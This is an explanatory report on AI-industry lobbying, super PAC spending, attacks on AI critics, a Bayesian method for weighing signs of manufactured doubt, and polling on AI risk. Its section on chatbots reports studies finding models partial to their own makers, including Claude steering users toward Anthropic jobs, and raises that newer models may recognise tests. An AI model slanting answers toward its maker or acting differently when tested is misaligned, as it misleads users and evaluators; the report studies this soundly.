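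Gage counts $72.3 million in spending by AI-focused super PACs across the whole election. Those that want light regulation spent $27.9 million, and those that want more regulation spent $44.4 million, or about 60% more. The second figure includes newer groups such as Guardrails Alliance, which draws on AI workers and teachers' unions.

Leading the Future backed the Republican in each of the three competitive general election races it entered, and all three candidates lost. It spent most of its general election money on safe seats. White points out that crypto and AI groups often back near-certain winners, which rewards loyalty and makes their success rate look better.

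The Democrats Public First backed won, including Wiener, the author of SB 1047, who will now go to Congress. Most of the Republicans it backed lost. A candidate's party therefore explains the results better than AI money does. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night. Guardrails Alliance and another new group, Tomorrow Together, beat every candidate they targeted, but nearly all were Republicans, and Gage herself warns that the effect of the money is hard to separate from that of the Democratic wave.

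In an exit poll that Gage cites, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thinks AI did not decide people's votes outside certain local races and ballot measures. Both can be true, because someone can care a lot about AI and still vote for the party they would have chosen anyway. Voters could express a view on data centres more directly in local ballot measures, and they went against the industry in 40 of 41.

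### Lobbying, attacks on critics and denial of the danger

Ordinary lobbying and election spending make up most of the record and are the best documented part of it. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million in gifts from AI companies, executives and investors to super PACs and dark money groups, and compares them to the oil industry. The comparison is fair on spending, but the total includes Anthropic's gifts to a group that wants stricter rules, so it doesn't measure opposition to regulation. The oil companies' political donations also weren't what created doubt about climate science.

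Attacks on critics are also well documented, although the sponsors dispute some of them. Nonzero's *AI and the New McCarthyism* describes Leamer using his own account to portray prominent AI critics unfavourably, around the time Senator Bernie Sanders hosted a discussion of AI's existential threat. Acutus went further in an article about John Sherman, a podcaster who warns about AI and had suggested that people would burn down data centres if they understood the risks. The site named the clients of his unrelated video business and said it had asked each whether they would keep working with him. Losing clients is harder for a critic to withstand than being called a doomer, so articles like this could silence people without disputing their claims about AI.

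There is much less evidence of organised denial that AI could cause a catastrophe. The most direct statement of such an aim is an August 2025 *Washington Post* report that Leading the Future wanted "to quash a philosophical debate" about AI overpowering humanity (quoted in Slashdot's *Pro-AI Group Launches First of Many Attack Ads for US Election*). The quoted words are the newspaper's, not the group's. A donor could also want to end the debate because it was producing laws they disliked, without arguing that the danger was unreal.

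According to Gage, the group usually argues that AI will bring abundance, that regulation protects established companies and helps China, and that one federal law should replace the states' laws. These are objections to the remedy, like the claims about petrol prices in the campaign against Kyoto. Hashim and Irwin report that in October 2026 the group even spent $200,000 supporting a co-sponsor of a bill called the AI Kill Switch Act.

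The 400 fake accounts came closest to a covert campaign of denial, because they dismissed concerns about AI itself. But they posted mainly about chip exports, and nobody has identified the client. Some of the articles that Urban Legend's influencers promoted attacked "AI doomers", and most of the clients behind them are also unknown. The networks' best-funded messages seldom addressed concerns about AI. Koltai examined more than 300 online ad campaigns and found that the ads often didn't mention AI.

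## Warning signs and how to weigh them

AI-industry groups have lobbied, hired publicists and asked for more evidence, but honest groups do these things too. An investigator therefore needs to know which activities are rare among honest groups and how much each should count. Researchers have published lists of the tactics companies use to mislead people about science, and these lists are a good starting point.

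### Two lists of tactics

In *The science of spin*, Goldberg and Vandenberg (2021) compared five cases: the tobacco industry, the coal industry (over black lung disease), the sugar industry, Syngenta (which makes the weedkiller atrazine), and the Marshall Institute with its associated scientists. They searched internal documents, books, articles and journalism for deceptive actions, starting with tobacco. They then did the same for the other four, adding tactics and adjusting definitions as they went. Their final list has 28 tactics, including some that an organisation had planned but perhaps never used.

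All five groups used five of the tactics. They attacked the design of unwelcome studies, recruited reputable supporters, misrepresented data, used exaggerated or absolute language, and influenced government. Goldberg and Vandenberg argue that these five tactics together are the strongest indication of manufactured doubt.

That doesn't follow from Goldberg and Vandenberg's data. They picked well-documented cases of deception and had no comparison group of honest disputes, so they could identify tactics that deceivers use but couldn't show that sincere people avoid them. Peer reviewers routinely attack study designs, and most charities recruit reputable supporters and lobby. Goldberg and Vandenberg partly acknowledge this, warning that some tactics have legitimate uses and that suppressing information is stronger evidence of deception than hosting a conference. They also say that all five cases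 depended on court-ordered disclosure.

Legg, Hatchard and Gilmore (2021) did a broader review in *The Science for Profit Model*, covering 68 publications on eight industries, from gambling to pharmaceuticals. They began with six categories from a 2010 paper by White and Bero, coded each publication line by line, and added a category whenever they found a strategy that didn't fit. When they noticed a gap, they looked for more literature to fill it. Their model has 5 broad strategies, divided into 19 narrower ones and then into 64 specific ones.

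Their list is therefore more complete, but it has the same limitation, because they included only publications about industries trying to influence science. One of the 64 strategies amounts to decoy research. *Developing and evaluating an educational intervention on conflicts of interest* gives the example of the sugar industry, which funded work on a vaccine against tooth decay to divert attention from eating less sugar. Such a vaccine would have been useful, so without the industry's internal papers an outsider could easily have mistaken the funding for generosity.

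The lists need some adapting for AI because Goldberg and Vandenberg define manufactured doubt as the misrepresentation of "knowable facts", and nobody yet knows how likely an AI catastrophe is. An investigator can still check claims about knowable things, such as what a company's tests found, who paid for an article, or how many researchers are worried.

### Nine signs

The table draws on both lists and on the climate record, and adds two signs that are new with AI. "Documented" and "inferred" mean the same as they do in the record of AI-industry groups.

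| Sign | Climate precedent | Where to look | Innocent explanation | Status for AI, December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings contradict public claims | ExxonMobil advertised doubt about a conclusion its scientists' papers accepted | Court discovery, whistleblowers, reviewers with inside access | Staff disagreed, or the statements concern different points | Documented in a mild form: Anthropic's August report left out how uncertain its estimate was |
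| A plan fixes the conclusion before the research | The 1998 plan drafted at the American Petroleum Institute | Leaks, court discovery | A draft that nobody approved | No such plan has come to light |
| Hidden payment of experts or other messengers | Willie Soon's undisclosed energy funding | Tax returns, grant agreements, public-records requests | Disclosure rules vary | Offers to influencers documented, most payments inferred; no documented case of a secretly paid scientist |
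| Proof standards that rise as evidence arrives | Contrarians denied the warming, then its cause, then its harm | Lobbying reports, testimony and comments on bills, in date order | A costlier rule needs stronger evidence | Calls for more evidence documented; a rising standard not shown |
| Attacks on messengers | The "scientific cleansing" charge against Ben Santer | Advertising archives, articles, agency contracts | Critics make mistakes that deserve correction | Documented; Leading the Future denies knowing about the articles on Acutus |
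| One vendor behind several "independent" voices | E. Bruce Harrison's firm planned to pay sceptics and arrange their media tours | Election filings (which list payments to vendors), client lists, website code | A few firms serve most of one party's clients | Documented for Urban Legend's influencers; most sponsors unknown |
| Invented or arranged citizens | The Global Climate Coalition's plan for letters from local business leaders | Platforms' account records, contracts | Real supporters often repeat the same message | More than 400 apparent fake accounts documented; client unknown |
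| News sites written for AI crawlers | None; the closest is the Oregon petition's imitation journal article | Website code, ownership records | Many ordinary sites want AI programs to read them | Documented for Acutus; no known effect on chatbots |
| Chatbots that play down their makers' risks | None | Repeated tests that swap company names; chatbots' built-in instructions | Training data can tilt answers by accident | Small biases about company scandals documented; none shown about catastrophe |

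The first two signs are the most telling, because a sincere organisation has little reason to contradict its own findings or to choose its conclusion in advance. They are also the hardest to find without internal documents.

A rising standard of proof is easier to research but harder to interpret. The tobacco industry worked with the American Petroleum Institute and other trade groups to change the law on how officials should judge research before citing it to support a policy, according to *How can the integrity of occupational and environmental health research be maintained*. A strict standard can be reasonable, so an investigator has to show that someone raised it after the evidence met the old one. In 2024, several opponents of California's SB 1047 said there was too little evidence of catastrophic risk. An investigator could ask them now what evidence would be enough, publish their answers,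 and return to them when such evidence appears.

Evidence that several people or groups use the same vendor also needs careful interpretation, since sharing a publicist is common. It matters more when they claim to be independent, as the Tobacco Industry Research Committee did. *Document analysis of the Foundation for a Smoke-Free World’s scientific outputs* reports that legal settlements in the late 1990s forced the committee and two other tobacco-funded organisations to close, and that a federal court later banned US tobacco companies from recreating them.

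One sign involves AI crawlers, which are programs that collect web pages for AI models to learn from or search. Johnston found that Acutus's operators had given specific AI crawlers liberal access to the site and added a file that described it to AI models as "independent journalism". Anyone could republish the articles for free. Almost nobody seems to have shared them on social media, but someone who asks a chatbot about an AI bill could receive an Acutus claim without visiting the site.

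Johnston doesn't report that this has happened. An investigator could test it by asking several chatbots about the subjects Acutus covered and checking which sources they cite. Even if chatbots did repeat its articles, that might not persuade readers. In *Production, Persuasion, and Power*, DiResta (2026) accepts that AI can increase the quantity and quality of foreign influence campaigns but says it is still unclear whether these campaigns change public opinion.

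### Do chatbots protect their makers?

An AI company could also influence people through its own chatbot. Oil companies had no equivalent. In the largest test of this, *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) collected 206 negative news stories about seven AI companies and asked 21 models from those companies to discuss them, using 25 differently worded prompts. Other AI models then rated each answer from 1 to 5 for how favourable it was to the company in the story. The researchers published their hypotheses and methods before running the test, so they could not choose an analysis to suit the results.

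A simple comparison of ratings would be misleading, because some models are kinder about everyone and some scandals are milder than others. Finke and Casper's statistical model allows for both. In essence, it measures

partiality = (own model on own stories − own model on other stories) − (other models on own stories − other models on other stories)

Suppose a company's models average 3.4 on stories about that company and 3.0 on stories about its rivals, while everyone else's models average 3.1 and 3.0. The gap is 0.4 points for the company's own models and 0.1 for the others, so the partiality is 0.3 points. The researchers divide this by 4, the distance between the lowest score of 1 and the highest of 5, which gives 0.075. The resulting scale runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that a model is entirely favourable about its maker and entirely unfavourable about everyone else.

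xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Models from Alibaba, Meta and Google showed no clear bias. On the five-point scale, the xAI figure is about 0.6 of a point and the OpenAI figure about 0.14, too little for a user to notice in one conversation but enough to matter over millions of them.

The newest model from each of the four companies was the least partial. The problem may be shrinking, or newer models may be better at recognising when they are being tested. The newest models in the study included Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, and their makers have since released newer ones.

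Finke and Casper could not determine the cause of the bias, but they suggest three possibilities. A company may have trained its model to protect its reputation. It may have introduced the bias by accident, for example by training on text written by its own employees. Or the model may have developed the tendency by itself. Only the first would be manufactured doubt, and the companies' published rules are evidence against it. OpenAI forbids its models to steer users towards an agenda, and Anthropic says it doesn't want Claude to "privilege Anthropic's interests". But Anthropic also tells Claude to be careful that its own actions don't harm the company's reputation, and Finke and Casper think this may conflict with even-handedness.

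*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) used subtler questions. In one, a user with an interesting job at one company had a better-paid but duller offer from another and asked for relevant research. When the offer came from Anthropic, 50% of Claude Fable 5's answers mentioned a paper arguing that employees can make dull jobs more meaningful, compared with only 15% when the user was thinking of leaving Anthropic. Claude also disclosed a possible conflict of interest in about 55% of its answers when Anthropic was making the offer. In these company tests, OpenAI's models were neutral and Google's leaned slightly against Google. Betley and colleagues warn against using the results to rank companies, because they developed most of the tests on Claude.

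The two studies disagree about OpenAI, perhaps because defending a company against a scandal is different from recommending it as an employer. A third, *Relative Bias* (2025), suggests that a model's answers also depend on how people access it. The public Meta AI chatbot answered ten sensitive questions about Meta differently from other companies' models, while the downloadable version of the same model, Llama 4, did not. If that holds more widely, Finke and Casper may have missed biases that companies add to their consumer products, because they tested models through a service for programmers. Companies can add such biases easily. Finke and Casper cite xAI's head of engineering, who confirmed that someone had changed Grok's instructions to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

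None of this shows that chatbots play down the danger of AI itself. In *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, Kauk (2026) asked 241 models for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. Their median answer was 10%, and in 88% of their answers they named loss of control over AI as the most likely cause. The median among 1,321 AI researchers who answered the same question in a 2023 survey was 5%, though more than half the researchers in the later survey that Scott Alexander cites said at least 10%.

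Kauk thinks the models are probably repeating what people have written, including expert surveys, so their answers are not independent evidence about the risk. The answers are evidence against a widespread effort to make chatbots reassuring, since anyone making that effort would have aimed for a lower number. But a company could let its chatbot admit that AI in general is dangerous and still have it defend the company's own models. A test for this could combine the methods by asking every chatbot how likely a particular company's next model is to escape human control, then repeating the question with other companies' names.

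### Polls as an early indicator

A partisan gap has already opened on at least some questions about AI, as might happen if organised doubt were working the way some researchers believe it did for climate change. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that in 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned that AI would end humanity. By September 2026 the figures were 61% and 44%.

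Polls that compare parties rather than ideologies asked different questions, so they can't be read as a trend. Pew Research Center's *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* found the two parties equally concerned in June 2025. A later YouGov survey asked about technology in general. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) found a wider gap, as did an AP-NORC poll described in Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). Navigator Research, a progressive polling project, found a smaller one in *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

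| Poll | View | Democrats | Republicans | Gap, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center, June 2025 | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| YouGov, March 2026 | Concerned that a technology will end the human race | 46% | 37% | 9 |
| YouGov, September 2026 | AI's risks are very serious | 53% | 29% | 24 |
| Labow, September 2026 | AI is developing too fast | 76% | 54% | 22 |
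| Navigator Research, October 2026 | There should be more regulation of AI | 74% | 61% | 13 |

The repeated YouGov question is the most informative, and its results don't look much like the work of a doubt campaign. Almost all of the change came from liberals growing more worried, while conservatives stayed where they were. By contrast, Republicans' worry about climate change fell by 26 points. A campaign could have stopped conservatives from becoming more worried too, but so could a Republican administration that favours the industry. Liberals may also have been reacting against that administration, much as Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula think Republicans reacted against Al Gore.

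Opinion on policy is less divided. Labow reports that similar shares of both parties want the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control, and that 39% of adults trust neither party to handle AI well. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found that 86% of Americans would require AI companies to meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development.

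An investigator should track the share of Republicans who want more regulation (61%). If that share fell after a campaign aimed at Republicans, and fell most where the campaign was heaviest, the campaign would be a plausible cause. A fall across the country would be harder to interpret, because Republican politicians might have changed their message at the same time.

### Weighing several signs together

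An investigator can combine signs using Bayes' rule, which is easiest to apply to odds. The odds of a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a 10% chance is odds of 1 to 9.

odds after a sign = odds before × (share of manufactured campaigns with the sign ÷ share of sincere campaigns with it)

In this example, whose numbers are all invented, 1,000 organised campaigns cast doubt on a danger. Of these, 100 are manufactured and 900 are sincere, so the chance that a given campaign is manufactured starts at 10%. An investigator then finds that one campaign made undisclosed payments to a spokesman, a sign found in 60% of manufactured campaigns and 10% of sincere ones. Because the sign is six times as common in manufactured campaigns, the odds that this one is manufactured rise from 1/9 to 6/9, which is a 40% chance.

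The investigator then finds another sign, an attack on a critic, which is four times as common in manufactured campaigns as in sincere ones. If the two signs are independent, the odds rise to 24/9, a probability of about 73%. But both signs might come from one publicist, whom sincere campaigns sometimes hire too. Among campaigns with hidden payments, the attack might then be only 1.5 times as common in the manufactured ones, and the odds would rise only to 9/9, a probability of 50%.

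| Invented example | Manufactured campaigns | Sincere campaigns | Chance that the campaign is manufactured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any evidence | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| With hidden payments | 60 | 90 | 40% |
| With an attack as well, if independent (80% against 20%) | 48 | 18 | 73% |
| With an attack as well, if the signs overlap (90% against 60%) | 54 | 54 | 50% |

Overlapping warning signs are a problem in the AI record. Acutus's article about John Sherman attacks a messenger, and the site's hidden operator suggests one vendor behind several voices. Because both signs come from one website, an investigator who counted them as separate discoveries would be too confident.

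A tactic that every deceiver uses can still be poor evidence, because sincere groups may use it too. All five of Goldberg and Vandenberg's groups attacked study designs. If 90% of sincere groups did so too, the ratio would be about 1.1 and the chance would rise only from 10% to 11%. Four of the five groups suppressed incriminating information. If only 5% of sincere groups did that, the ratio would be 16 and the chance would rise from 10% to 64%. The 90% and 5% are guesses. To measure the real rates, researchers would need to look for the same 28 tactics in disputes where the doubters were sincere or turned out to be right.

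Failing to find a sign is also evidence, but only if the investigator would probably have found it if it existed. In the example, a thorough search that turns up no hidden payments lowers the chance from 10% to about 5%. If only one in ten such payments ever becomes public, finding none lowers it only to 9.5%. So the absence of a leaked AI counterpart to the 1998 oil industry plan is only slightly reassuring.

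The conclusion also depends on the starting figure. Someone who began at 50% would reach 86% after the first sign in the example, while someone who began at 10% would reach 40%. They could agree about all the evidence and still disagree about how likely a campaign is, so an investigator should publish the starting figure and the ratios along with the conclusion.

### How honest people come to be accused

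In the invented example, 90 of the 150 campaigns with hidden payments are sincere. An investigator who accused all 150 would be wrong 60% of the time, even though hidden payments are six times as common among manufactured campaigns as among sincere ones. The error rate is this high because most of the campaigns in the whole example, with or without hidden payments, are sincere.

Long lists make the problem worse. Suppose that each of the 28 tactics occurs in 10% of sincere campaigns, independently of the others. About 95% of sincere campaigns would then show at least one tactic, and about 54% would show three or more. Someone looking for matches would therefore nearly always find some, even in a sincere campaign. It is safer to decide beforehand which signs would count and how many would be enough.

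The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are an example of how these signs can mislead. They are reputable, they criticise the methods behind estimates of AI risk, and they argue about how to measure that risk. All three resemble tactics on Goldberg and Vandenberg's list, but they are also normal for academics who disagree with the estimates. Accusing them of manufacturing doubt would require evidence that they don't believe what they say, or that a sponsor directs them.

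Companies can fall under suspicion in the same way. The strategies Legg and colleagues describe include withholding evidence from courts by calling it proprietary. Anthropic's redactions from METR's report look similar, but safety may be a legitimate reason for them.

Goldberg and Vandenberg also distinguish people who manufacture doubt from those who pass it on, often without knowing where it came from. Joseph Fuller, the Harvard professor, helped Acutus look respectable by giving it an interview, but only because the site's operators had misled him.

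### The same test on a safety group

An investigator who applies these tests only to the industry will miss any faults in the groups that warn about AI. Those groups don't manufacture doubt about AI's dangers, but they could spread alarm that they know to be exaggerated, and the same kinds of records would show this.

Public First Action, the nonprofit at the centre of the safety side's political network, shows some of the same signs as Leading the Future, such as unnamed donors and one organisation behind several voices. In the nonprofit's favour, Anthropic disclosed its gift, and election filings link the nonprofit to its super PACs.

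These signs are so common in American politics that their ratios are close to 1 for both networks. Better evidence would be an internal document showing that Public First Action's staff thought the danger was much smaller than they told voters, or that they planned to frighten people regardless of what researchers found. No such document has come to light, but that is only weak evidence of honesty, because outsiders have seen few internal papers from either Public First Action or Leading the Future.

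The research on the industry needs the same scrutiny. AISST, a student AI safety group, paid for Finke and Casper's study of chatbots. Finke and Casper disclosed the funding and published their code. Their results don't suit a simple campaign against the industry, since they cleared Google and Meta and found a bias at Anthropic, the company with the closest ties to the safety movement. They also thanked Nathan Calvin of Encode, whose suspicious email started the Acutus investigation, and Garrison Lovely, who reported on Greg Brockman's donations. People who work on the same subject often help each other, but an investigator shouldn't treat their findings as independent.

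One reader of Johnston's Acutus article made a similar point in the comments. The reader praised the investigation but thought the site looked more like the work of someone unprincipled and ignorant of journalism than of a mastermind, and that Model Republic, which published the article, should disclose its own funding sources.
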